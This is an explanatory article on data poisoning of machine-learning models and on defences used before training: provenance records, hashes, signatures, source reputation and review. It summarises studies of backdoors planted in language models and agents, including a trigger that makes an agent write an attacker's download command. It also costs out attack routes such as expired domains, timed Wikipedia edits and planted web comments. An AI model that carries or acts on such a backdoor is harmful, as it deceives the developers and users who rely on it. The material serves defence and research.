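# Provenance tracking, source reputation and human review of external content used for model retraining

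## What is data poisoning, and where can it be stopped before training?

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. The model may be a spam filter, an image classifier or a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Developers of all three rely on external content, which is material that people outside their control wrote or could have altered, such as crawled web pages, forum posts, licensed files and user feedback. An attacker who can write to one of those sources may therefore be able to poison a model without access to the developer's computers.

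Developers can apply four controls before such material reaches a model. They can record each document's provenance, meaning where it came from, when they collected it and what they did to it afterwards. They can estimate the reputation of the source, which may be a website, an account or a supplier. They can have people read a selection of the documents. Where retraining would otherwise run automatically, they can require human approval and limit how much new material enters and how fast.

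### How models learn, and why developers retrain them

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that software uses to compute how likely each possible next word is in a text. During training, the software compares these probabilities with the word that comes next in a document, then adjusts the weights to make that word slightly more likely. It repeats this step across an enormous body of text. The procedure does not check whether a sentence is true or who wrote it, so a planted claim changes the weights in the same way as an honest one. A spam filter learns on the same principle from examples labeled "spam" or "not spam".

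Developers usually train a language model first on general text, in a long run called pretraining, and then on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, in a shorter run called fine-tuning. Here, "retraining" means any further training on newly collected data, from a fresh pretraining run to a daily update.

Developers retrain models partly because a model's weights contain nothing about events after its training data ends. They also retrain to correct drift, a change in the data over time that makes an old model less accurate. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US signals-intelligence agency issued with partner agencies, treats drift as a security matter. Digital Watch's *NSA and allies set AI data security standards* lists drift among the guidance's core risks, alongside tampered supply chains and deliberate poisoning. Developers correct drift by collecting fresh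 data, and poisoners depend on that collection to get their material into the training set.

Attackers keep changing tactics to evade spam and malware detectors, so operators retrain the detectors on incoming samples, including those the attackers send. Xiong, Buffett and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development*, point out that developers usually guard an initial training set closely, but an outsider can influence retraining just by feeding inputs to the running system. Outsiders can also influence retraining through user feedback. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, designed to learn language from conversations with users, learned offensive statements from them.

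### What attackers want

*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) sorts poisoning attacks by aim into indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks. NIST, the US standards institute, used slightly different names for the three types and gave each its own heading in the 2023 edition of its taxonomy of attacks.

An indiscriminate attack lowers the model's overall quality. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* describes a movement that hopes to fill the web with misleading material until future chatbots become too unreliable to use. The article notes that developers filter and clean their data, which makes commercial models hard targets.

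A targeted attack changes a model's output on one subject and leaves its other outputs unchanged. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a company that floods inboxes with spam containing a competitor's name. The spam filter learns to associate the name with spam and sends the competitor's genuine promotions to the junk folder.

An attacker who poisons a language model's training data aims to slant its answers. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained small models on web text mixed with small amounts of planted comments that praised one company over a rival. They then measured how often each model rated a sentence favouring the praised company as more likely than the same sentence with the names swapped. For their largest model, this rate rose from 52.5% to 71.5% with the largest amount of planted comments.

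Attempts of this kind exist outside the laboratory, though their effect on training is harder to establish. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* reports a coordinated effort by the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social-media accounts, to make AI models repeat its propaganda. Follow-up research found that popular chatbots cited the network's sites. This doesn't prove poisoning, because a chatbot that searches the web can cite a page that was never in its training data.

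A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a certain input, the trigger, is present. Otherwise the model behaves normally. Cinà and colleagues describe a well-known demonstration in which a sticker on a stop sign made an image classifier label it as a speed-limit sign. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) extends the concern to agents, models that operate software on a user's behalf, where the hidden behaviour would be an action rather than a sentence.

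How easily a developer would notice a successful attack depends on its aim. General damage to the model shows up in any quality test. A slant on one subject shows up only if testers ask about that subject, and a backdoor shows up only if they happen to use its trigger.

### One web page on its way into a model

A stranger might plant a comment under an online newspaper article. A crawler, a program that downloads web pages in bulk, fetches the page. Extraction software strips out menus and other clutter and keeps the plain text. Filters discard pages that are too short, too repetitive, in the wrong language or badly written, and deduplication removes copies. The developer then accepts what remains into the training set, a step called ingestion. After that, the developer trains the model and releases it to users.

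Graf and colleagues estimated how often a planted comment would end up in training data. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web crawls that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. To avoid disturbing live sites, they replaced the real comments with test text in saved copies of such pages. They then ran the copies through the extraction and filtering steps behind Dolma 3, an openly documented training corpus. The table applies their rates to 100,000 crawled pages, rounding the counts, and marks where each of the four controls can act.

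| Stage | Pages that could carry, or still carry, the planted comment | Where the controls act |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | 3,400 | The provenance record begins; source reputation guides which sites to fetch |
| Text extraction | 2,440 | The record notes how the text changed |
| Rule-based filters (length, repetition, blocklists) | 700 | Source reputation can add a score or a block |
| English-language filter | 280 | The record notes the result |
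| Quality filter | 130 | Source reputation can raise or lower the threshold |
| Deduplication | 130 | The record can keep the origins of the removed copies |
| Ingestion | 130, if nothing else intervenes | People read a selection; limits cap the amount from each source; someone approves the batch |
| Training | | Rate limits restrict how often a run starts |
| Release | | A person approves the new model, or keeps the old one |

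About one page in 750 gets through. That could be enough for an attack, which may need only a few hundred documents. It is 0.13% of Common Crawl, a larger share than Wikipedia has in Dolma 3 (0.067% of documents). The estimate could be too high or too low because it rests on a single filtering pipeline and counts every page with a visible comment section as open to the attacker, although some sites would block automated posting.

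The filters also remove pages mostly for reasons unrelated to poisoning, such as being too short or not in English. Of the pages that survived extraction, 5.5% passed all filters with the planted text and 7.2% passed with their natural comments, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. Even if the planted text caused the whole difference, it would account for only 1.7 percentage points of the 94.5% removed.

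Some poisoning routes are closed by accident. Advertisements also let outsiders put text on someone else's page, but they failed completely in the same study because Common Crawl saves the page before the advertisement loads. Where developers have another model rewrite web text before training, the rewriting removed cruder kinds of poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies, so developers can't rely on it to prevent slanted answers.

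The comment example also shows why it matters whether trust is assigned to a whole domain, a page or part of a page. If a record lists only the web domain, the stranger's comment is attributed to the newspaper and benefits from its good reputation. Graf and colleagues observe that current pipelines mostly work on whole documents and do not separate an article from the comments beneath it. They suggest handling comment text separately, or giving less weight to pages with open, unauthenticated forms. Both depend on information that the developer has to capture early. RAND's *Data Provenance*, citing the start-up Cleanlab, notes that tracking typically begins at the point of collection.

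### Why the step before ingestion matters

A developer can delete a bad document before training, but afterwards its influence is spread across the weights and mixed with that of every other document, so there is no single entry to delete. Graf and colleagues warn that fixing poisoned pretraining data may require retraining from scratch. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) likewise lists retraining or withdrawing the model among the responses that some incidents require. Retraining helps only if the developer can identify which documents to leave out, which may be guesswork without a record of where they came from.

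Evidence on whether later training on clean data removes the poison is mixed, and the result seems to depend on the attacker's aim. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* cites earlier experiments in which behaviours planted in pretraining data survived both fine-tuning and training on human preferences. The brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted mostly faded. In their largest model, which had 1.3 billion weights, the planted text added 19 percentage points before fine-tuning and 2.6 after it, and the smaller models kept a larger share of the effect. Commercial models are far larger still, so the trend is mildly encouraging for slanted answers. It is weak evidence about backdoors, because ordinary fine-tuning examples may never activate them.

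Poisoning is also hard to detect. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that a backdoored model may pass standard benchmarks and fail only when its trigger is present. Some methods search a finished model for triggers. Cinà and colleagues describe one that looks for the smallest change that flips an image classifier's answer. If a small patch is enough, the classifier probably contains a backdoor. An attacker who knows the method can make the trigger harder to reconstruct.

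Controls before ingestion protect only the data that the developer handles. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model inherits the effects of any poisoned data that an earlier developer let in, and someone who pays an outside firm for training has to trust that firm.

### How the controls differ from filters and from tests of the finished model

A content filter scores only the text, so it gives a paragraph recommending a medicine the same score whether the paragraph has been on a hospital site for ten years or someone posted it on 4,000 forums from an account opened yesterday. Provenance and source reputation can distinguish the two cases. Human reviewers read the text too, but they can consider its history alongside it. Caps and approvals limit how much a missed attack can add before someone looks, without requiring a verdict on each document.

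*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that inspecting text alone can be insufficient to detect poisoning. The researchers prepared question-and-answer pairs for fine-tuning that looked harmless but taught a model to like a particular public figure, religion or country. Two kinds of filter, one based on unusual word frequencies and one on a language model's judgement, flagged less than 6% of the poisoned pairs, a rate comparable to their false-alarm rate on clean data. Telling the judging model exactly how the attack worked and what its target was made little difference. The same kinds of filter caught every poisoned example in a more conventional backdoor dataset, so weak filters do not explain the result.

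Tests after training worked better in some cases. When the researchers questioned the finished models directly, a judging model flagged a problem in every test of the openly biased ones. It also flagged a problem in 30% of tests of a clean model, which would cause many false alarms in practice. Direct questioning performed substantially worse when the researchers hid the bias behind a trigger.

These results come from a narrow setting. In the main experiments, the attacker wrote every pair in the file, which fits a dishonest supplier much better than a stranger adding comments to a web crawl. Draganov and colleagues saw nothing suspicious in their samples, but they did not formally test whether human reviewers would. They recommend combining provenance with audits of the dataset and the trained model. For a file like theirs, the supplier's identity and past conduct may be the most useful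 evidence a developer has before training.

That evidence can also mislead. A supplier with an honest record can sell one bad file, and an attacker can buy a respected website or send feedback slowly enough to stay under any cap. The controls also have drawbacks when nobody is attacking. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn that aggressive filtering can remove minority dialects and specialised technical writing, and a strict rule about sources could easily do the same. Human review takes staff time, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang consider an exhaustive manual audit infeasible at the scale of a language model's data. Delaying retraining leaves a spam filter a few days behind the spammers. Whether a control is worth having therefore depends on how much it reduces the risk from a particular attacker and on how serious its drawbacks are.

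## How much poisoned content is enough, and how does it enter a training set?

About 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor in a language model, and the number does not seem to rise with the size of the model. Before 2025, researchers usually measured poisoned content as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look fairly safe. A large model may be trained on trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words), and 0.1% of a trillion is a billion tokens, more than most attackers could hope to place on the web.

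### How many documents a backdoor needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch to test whether the percentage of poisoned documents matters. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The standard runs used about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, which meant 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through this text and ran every combination three times, because training involves chance. In extra runs, they trained the two smallest sizes on half or twice as much clean text.

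The poisoned documents all created the same backdoor, which made the model write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers had each model continue ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity is high when a language model assigns a text low probability, as it does with gibberish. An increase of 50 already meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

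The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The attack worked about equally well on both, even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller for the largest model.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the diluting effect of extra clean text. But doubling the clean text for a model of fixed size also made little difference, so this can't be the whole explanation. Another likely reason is that the trigger almost never appears in clean documents, so training on them rarely changes how the model responds to it.

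Another set of experiments, which needed less computing, used a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. The researchers took a model with 6.9 billion weights, halfway through its training, and continued training it with between 0.1% and 5% poison. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had read. But the model needed more of them in total when many were packed into the same batch, the group of texts processed before each adjustment of the weights. Souly and colleagues suspect that success depends on how many separate adjustments include some poison. If they are right, spreading poisoned examples across batches helps the attacker, and text that enters through a web crawl is already scattered.

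The pattern also held when the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight chatbot on a mixture of clean examples and poisoned ones that taught it to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack. Fine-tuning data is harder for a stranger to reach than the open web, but developers often buy it from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate.

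### Whether the poison survives later training

Few people use a model straight from pretraining, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the fine-tuning that turns such a model into a chatbot. They acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a speed that varied with how the poisoned text had been spread through the training data.

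An earlier experiment did follow the poison through to the finished chatbot. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of good answers and on pairs of better and worse answers. Three of the four planted behaviours survived:

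- writing gibberish after a trigger, which the poisoned models did on up to 100% of prompts;
- repeating private instructions after a trigger;
- favouring one product or false fact over another, with no trigger at all.

The fourth was a backdoor meant to switch off the model's safety training. Its trigger often made the model incoherent, but the researchers found no consistent rise in harmful answers.

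Zhang and colleagues also tested lower doses of the gibberish attack and report a clear effect from 0.001% upwards, but not at 0.0001%. Every model read 100 billion tokens, so those shares amount to 1 million and 100,000 tokens. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, a dose of 100 documents, or about 168,000 tokens, failed, while one of 420,000 tokens succeeded. The two experiments therefore agree quite well when both doses are measured in tokens. Zhang and colleagues could not have distinguished the effect of the count from that of the percentage, because all their models read the same amount of text.

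*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tested a more dangerous behaviour, writing a command that would download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, again on 100 billion tokens with 0.1% poison, and then made them into agents that write commands for a computer to execute. All the later training used clean data and consisted of worked examples, then preference comparisons, then practice on tasks that software could check.

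One kind of trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request. The 4-billion-weight agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts with the ordinary trigger, compared with 10.5% with the rare one.

Counting the best of 32 tries makes sense from the attacker's perspective, since an attacker may need only one success among many users. A single request produced the command less often, 50.9% of the time with the ordinary trigger and 1.8% with the rare one. The rare trigger's successes were clustered. If every prompt had carried the same 1.8% chance on every try, about 44% of prompts would have produced the command at least once, four times the observed rate. Differences between the three training runs, whose rates ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%,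 explain some of the gap. Most of it must come from differences between prompts, a few of which set off the backdoor fairly often while the rest hardly ever did.

At the same dose and with the same ordinary trigger, writing the poisoned documents in a different style reduced the success rate from 92.7% to 3.2%. Any figure for how much poisoned content is enough therefore applies only to documents like the ones tested.

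The researchers then reduced the dose for the 4-billion-weight agent, using the rare trigger and one training run at each level. The attack succeeded on 20.0% of prompts at a dose of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005%. They attribute the slight rise at the lowest dose to chance, which is plausible, since 1.4% means about 14 prompts in a thousand. On the same tasks without the trigger, the agent never produced the command. The lowest dose still amounted to 2,500 documents and 500,000 tokens, slightly more text than had reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' models. Either a specific command is harder to plant than gibberish or the later training removed much of the effect, and the experiment doesn't show which.

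Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After all the later training, the poisoned agents got the first part of a command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean agent.

It's unclear what happens in much larger models, including current commercial chatbots. With the ordinary trigger, the agent backdoor's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion weights to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The planted brand preferences that Graf and colleagues studied showed the opposite trend. In their smallest model, which had 65 million weights, 7.4 of the original 18.6 percentage points survived fine-tuning. In their largest model, fine-tuning removed the whole effect when the poison was written as plain comments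 without question-and-answer labels, the form hardest to filter out.

The table puts the lower doses side by side, along with the main result for agents. "Later training" means everything after pretraining.

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Poison, in tokens | Share of training text | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, 100 documents | Gibberish after a trigger | 168,000 | 0.00006% to 0.0014% | Attack failed |
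| Souly and colleagues, 250 documents | Gibberish after a trigger | 420,000 | 0.00016% to 0.0035% | Worked at every size; later training not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 1 million | 0.001% | Survived later training |
| Graf and colleagues, largest model | Preference for one company | 520,000 | 0.001% | 11.2 points before later training, 2.3 after |
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 4 billion weights | Attacker's command, rare trigger | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% of prompts in 32 tries, after later training |
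| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 4 billion weights | Attacker's command, ordinary trigger | 100 million | 0.1% | 92.7% of prompts in 32 tries, after later training |

### When to use a count and when to use a percentage

The number of poisoned documents or tokens is a better guide to whether a narrow attack will work than their percentage of the training set. The evidence is strongest for triggers, but slanted answers seem to behave similarly, at least before fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues report doses as percentages, which can be converted to token counts because their models trained on about 40 tokens per weight. The dose was 260,000 tokens for the 65-million-weight model at 0.01% poison, and 284,000 tokens for the 709-million-weight model at 0.001%. Although the percentages differ tenfold, these similar counts raised the planted preference by similar amounts, 9.5 and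 11.1 points respectively. Ten times as much poison raised it by 18.6 and 17.6 points. The comparison is rough, and the researchers did not design their experiment to test it, but the results fit the count much better than the percentage.

A limit set as a percentage therefore gets weaker as the training set grows. Suppose a developer lets any one source supply up to 0.001% of the text. In a training set of 12 billion tokens, that source could add 120,000 tokens, less than the dose that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiment. In a set of 260 billion tokens, it could add 2.6 million, about six times the dose that worked.

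Percentages are a more useful measure when the attacker wants to make a model worse in general. False statements on thousands of subjects do not all teach the model the same thing, and each one competes with accurate text on its subject. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) notes that modern neural networks tolerate large amounts of random error in their training labels, but that a minute amount of deliberately chosen error can cause a specific mistake. An attacker would presumably have to corrupt a noticeable share of the training data to do general damage.

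A percentage is also the natural way to describe an attacker's access, meaning the share of a dataset the attacker could alter. Multiplying that share by the size of the dataset gives a count, which can be compared with the number of poisoned examples an attack needs.

### Buying old web addresses and editing before a snapshot

Most earlier research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could alter the training data. Carlini and colleagues found two ways an outsider with little money could alter widely used datasets.

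The first attack exploits image datasets that contain captions and web addresses but no pictures. Many large datasets are built this way because storing and republishing the pictures would be expensive and could breach copyright. Each developer who wants the dataset downloads the pictures from the listed addresses, sometimes years after the curator compiled them. By then some of the domains have expired, and anyone can buy them and serve different pictures from the old addresses. This is called split-view poisoning because the curator and the developer see different pictures at the same address.

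For less than $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset studied. The share that $1,000 would buy depended mostly on the dataset's age. It was about 0.01% for some recent datasets and 0.61% for a collection of faces from 2014, according to the paper's table (its text gives slightly higher figures). New datasets were still vulnerable. One set of 747 million images took nearly a year to collect, and by the day it was released, 0.1% of the images were already on expired domains that $1,000 would have covered.

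The researchers also checked whether anyone still downloaded these lists. They bought six expired domains from each dataset, served no images, and logged the requests. Using a strict definition of a download, they counted more than 800 that an attacker could have poisoned. They also altered 1,000 images in their own copy of a dataset of 400 million and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen picture in the intended way 60% of the time. The altered images made up 0.00025% of the dataset, and $60 could have bought 40 times as many.

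Dataset publishers can counter split-view poisoning by publishing a hash, a short fingerprint, of each file so that downloaders can detect a substitution. The attack matters less for text because Common Crawl distributes pages as its crawler saved them, so every developer who uses a given crawl gets the same text. An attacker would have to change a page before the crawler saves it.

In the second method, frontrunning poisoning, an attacker edits a Wikipedia article just before it is copied into a snapshot. Wikipedia's volunteers typically undo vandalism within minutes, so a bad edit made at a random moment will probably be gone before anyone copies the page. But Wikipedia forbids developers from crawling the live site and offers them complete snapshots instead, twice a month for the English edition. The snapshot software works through the articles in a predictable order at a fairly steady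 pace, and Carlini and colleagues found that an outsider could predict when it would reach a given article to within a minute. An edit timed this way stays in the snapshot, however quickly a volunteer reverts it on the live page.

Carlini and colleagues conservatively estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia in this way. Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of the training text for OLMo, an open model, and Zhang and colleagues multiply the two figures to estimate that an attacker could poison at most about 0.27% of that training set through Wikipedia. In a set of 100 billion tokens, that is 270 million tokens, more than 600 times the dose that produced gibberish. A few hundred well-timed edits could therefore be enough to plant a single backdoor, and they would be much harder to notice than changes to 6.5% of the encyclopedia.

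The ceiling depends heavily on the training set. In the newer Dolma 3, where Wikipedia's share is far smaller, the same 6.5% comes to only about 0.004% of documents. The ceiling is an estimate of what an attacker could poison, since the researchers did not vandalise Wikipedia to test it. They notified Wikipedia and suggested taking articles in random order, or holding edits back until moderators have time to revert the bad ones.

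### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia and lists of image addresses are known targets with maintainers who can fix them. The rest of the web has no such maintainer, and it supplies most of the text that language models read. For comments planted there, Graf and colleagues arrived at their figure of 0.13% of crawled pages by multiplying the chances of three steps:

chance of inclusion = (page has comments) × (text extraction keeps the comment) × (filters keep the page)

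The three chances are 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5%, which multiply to about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives the result as 0.15%, but the difference hardly matters given the other uncertainties.

If each attempt has a 0.13% chance of getting a poisoned page into the training set, an attacker who wants 250 such pages needs roughly 190,000 attempts (250 ÷ 0.0013). Most attempts would end immediately because the page has no comment section. The attacker would post on only 3.4% of the pages, or about 6,300 comments, which an automated program could easily manage.

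The figure is uncertain, partly because many comment sections require an account. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, Graf and colleagues found that 23% accepted comments from people without one. An attacker without accounts would have to try about 820,000 pages to post the same number of comments, around 6,300. The calculation also leaves out moderators and spam filters.

However, the calculation assumes that the attacker chooses pages blindly. Developers of open models publish their filters, so an attacker could learn which kinds of page usually pass and target those. Graf and colleagues tried one form of this by having a language model rewrite comments over several rounds, using the filters' decisions as feedback, but this did not make the comments significantly more likely to pass. This may be because the filters mostly respond to the page around the comment, in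 which case choosing better pages would help an attacker more than rewording the comments. The researchers also warn that an attacker could more easily saturate a language with little text online.

The greatest uncertainty is whether 250 poisoned comments would be enough. That figure comes from documents that averaged about 1,680 tokens, whereas the comments that Graf and colleagues planted averaged 37.5 words, or around 50 tokens. Souly and colleagues' documents were all of roughly similar length, so their main experiment can't show whether a model needs 250 separate exposures or 420,000 tokens of poison. If the number of exposures matters, 250 short comments might be enough, and the estimate of 190,000 attempts stands. If the number of tokens matters, the attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments of that length, which means posting around 210,000 and trying more than six million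 pages. The attacker could also write longer comments. The experiment with crowded batches gives some support to the idea that exposures matter, but nobody has tested a backdoor planted through short comments.

The numbers are less favourable to an attacker who wants to slant a model's answers. The smallest amount of poisoned text used in Graf and colleagues' largest model was 520,000 tokens, or about 10,400 comments. It shifted the model's preference by 11.2 points before fine-tuning but only 2.3 after. On these figures, a company trying to improve how chatbots describe it would have to post about 260,000 comments for a small effect that might disappear in a larger model.

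Attackers cannot use advertisements to get poisoned text into Common Crawl, because it saves each page before the advertisements load. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in its saved pages. They then revisited 10,000 pages with a crawler that behaves like a full browser and waits for advertisements to load. Three-quarters of the slots now held an advertisement inside a frame whose contents the browser hides from the surrounding page. About 6% contained readable text, but this was only the advertising network's own links and scraps of program code. So advertisements would not get poisoned text into a training set even if a developer's crawler loaded them, at least until advertisers or browsers change how they display advertisements.

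Poisoned content can also enter a training set in other ways, including through the feedback a product collects from its users. For most of these, no one has published an estimate as detailed as the one for comments.

### What people have tried outside the laboratory

Poison Fountain, an activist project that became public in January 2026, asks website owners to help feed poisoned material to AI companies' crawlers. Its supporters want to damage AI models in general, but no public evidence shows that they have changed one. The figure of 250 documents is a poor guide to their chances, because it applies to many documents that all teach a model the same response to one trigger. For general damage, the poisoned share of the training data matters more, and a volunteer project would have to reach a great many pages to affect that share. The Pravda network of pro-Russian sites repeats a consistent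 set of claims, which is closer to what the experiments tested, but its effect on training is also unproven.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used split-view poisoning. They searched for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different images. In a dataset of about three million images, they checked every domain that hosted more than ten images and found only one such case. Its new owner was a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. In a dataset of 400 million images, they sampled a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and none looked malicious.

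This is moderately reassuring about those two datasets up to 2022, but we can infer little from it about text or later attacks. The search also depended on knowing what the original images looked like. The researchers had the original files for the smaller dataset, but nobody had kept the originals for the larger one, so the researchers compared numerical summaries of the images instead.

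## What does a provenance record contain, and what does it prove?

*PROV-DM*, a general vocabulary for provenance records from the web standards body W3C, defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something. For a crawled page, the entities are the page and the text files made from it. The activities are steps such as fetching and filtering, and the people include the author and whoever runs the crawler.

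Even a minimal record can be useful. If the curators of the 400-million-image dataset had stored a short fingerprint of each original, the researchers who searched it for past attacks could have seen which files had changed.

### The record for one page

The table shows an invented record for a newspaper article with reader comments. The developer extracts the text and later has a language model rewrite it for training.

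| Field | Example entry | How the developer knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Address | The article's full web address, and any address the server redirected to | The crawler logs it |
| Time of fetch | 3 March 2026, 04:12 UTC | The crawler's clock |
| Content hash | A 64-character fingerprint of the page as fetched | Software computes it |
| Author or account | A reporter's byline; the account names of 14 commenters | Copied from the page |
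| Licence | None stated | Copied from the page, or supplied by the publisher |
| Extraction tool | Name and version, with a hash of the extracted text | The tool logs it |
| Later transformations | Passed the language filter; two copies removed; phone numbers masked | Each program logs its own step |
| Parent documents | For the rewritten text: the identifier of the extracted text | The rewriting program logs it |
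| Generating model | For the rewritten text: the model's name, version and instructions | The rewriting program logs it |

The developer's software produces most of these entries, but the author, account names and licence come from the page, and whoever controls the page can write anything there. An attacker can also put an old publication date on a new article. The fetch time is more reliable because it comes from the developer's clock. A useful record therefore marks which entries the developer observed and which it copied from the page.

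Ideally, each comment has its own entry, so a developer who later finds a bad comment can look up everything else from the same account.

### How a hash exposes an altered file

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and even the smallest change to the file gives a completely different one. Carlini and colleagues recommend SHA-256 for datasets, which produces a string of 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that give the same SHA-256 string.

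Suppose a publisher releases a dataset of three text files and records the SHA-256 hash of each. Someone then changes one letter in the second file before a developer trains on the dataset.

| File | Text when recorded | Recorded hash starts with | Text before training | New hash starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | abc | ba7816bf | abc | ba7816bf |
| 2 | hello | 2cf24dba | Hello | 185f8db3 |
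| 3 | hello world | b94d27b9 | hello world | b94d27b9 |

The developer recomputes the hashes just before training. Files 1 and 3 match the record and file 2 doesn't, so the developer discards file 2 or replaces it from a clean copy. *Trainwreck* (2023), a paper on an attack that damages image classifiers through their training data, recommends keeping such a copy for this purpose. Nobody has to judge the content to make the comparison, so it works equally well on changes that no human would notice.

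How well a hash protects against tampering depends on the hash function. *Trainwreck* warns that if the publisher used an older function such as MD5, an attacker may be able to make a poisoned file match the original's hash. The practical attacks on MD5 mostly let someone prepare two files with the same hash, one harmless and one poisoned. They are therefore more useful to a dishonest supplier than to an outsider, who has to match a file somebody else wrote.

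### Signatures and append-only logs

A list of hashes is only useful if the attacker can't edit the list too. Publishers can protect it with a digital signature, in four steps:

1. The publisher hashes every file and puts the hashes in a manifest, a file that also holds the other fields of the record.
2. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that nobody else should have.
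3. The developer downloads the files and the manifest, then uses the publisher's public key to check that the signature fits the manifest.
4. The developer hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.

Verification fails at the last step if an attacker changes file 2, and at the third step if the attacker also writes the new hash into the manifest. The old signature no longer matches the changed manifest, and making a new one requires the private key.

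An append-only log makes changes visible even when an attacker has stolen the key or the publisher is dishonest. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one. Suppose the publisher logged the original manifest on Monday, and on Thursday a thief signs and logs a new one containing the altered hash for file 2. The signature is valid, but the log shows both hashes and the order in which they appeared. If the thief deletes or edits Monday's entry, the hash in the next entry no longer matches. Someone who controls the entire log could recalculate every later entry, so other people need to hold copies of it, or at least of its latest hash.

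The NSA recommends a signed, append-only log for training data. Whoever revises the data should sign the revision, and each lasting change, even cropping an image, should become a new entry with a note of what changed. The NSA also accepts that developers sometimes need to delete old material, which conflicts with an append-only log. One solution is to delete the document but keep its hash.

Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log for another reason. A dishonest or hacked maintainer could send a clean dataset list to most people and a poisoned one to a chosen victim. If everyone can compare their list with the same log, the victim can detect the difference.

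### A system that combines all three

*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes a system for machine learning that combines hashes, signatures and a shared log. The researchers adapted it from an earlier system for authenticating photographs, videos and sound recordings, and found that few changes were needed. A publisher signs a manifest for each dataset, each piece of training software and each finished model. The manifest's main fields are an identifier, the location of the master copy, the format, a copyright notice, the hashes, and pointers to the manifests of any objects from which this one was derived.

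The pointers link separate records into a family tree. When a developer fine-tunes a downloaded model, the new model's manifest points to the old model and to the fine-tuning data. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, someone with a database of these manifests can search for every model descended from that dataset.

Photographs come in standard formats with room for extra information, but text datasets often have formats of their own, and inserting a manifest could break the programs that read them. Stokes and colleagues therefore allow the manifest to be stored in a separate file beside the dataset or in an online database. For a large dataset, a single hash shows only that something changed somewhere in the file. The system can instead hash the file in chunks, which narrows down where the change is and lets several computers check the file at once. If the chunks match the batches used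 in training, the developer can check each batch again as training proceeds, but the publisher then has to supply a separate set of hashes for every batch size a developer might choose.

The design assumes that the computers, the log and the organisations that vouch for people's keys are secure. Stokes and colleagues built the system as a working web service, but they report no test against an attack. They claim to prevent only one class of data poisoning, in which an honest publisher signs the data and someone alters it later, inside an organisation or in transit over a network. Planted comments and well-timed Wikipedia edits fall outside this class because the poison is already in the text when someone first hashes it.

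### Unchanged, authentic and true

A verified provenance record can support the claims that a file is unchanged since someone recorded it and that it came from the named source. It can't show that what the file says is true, although people often treat it as a general sign that a document is safe.

The claim that a file is unchanged is the easiest to establish. Proving it requires a strong hash and a record that an attacker can't rewrite. The hash can reveal only changes made after it was computed, so the earlier a developer hashes a document, the more tampering they can detect.

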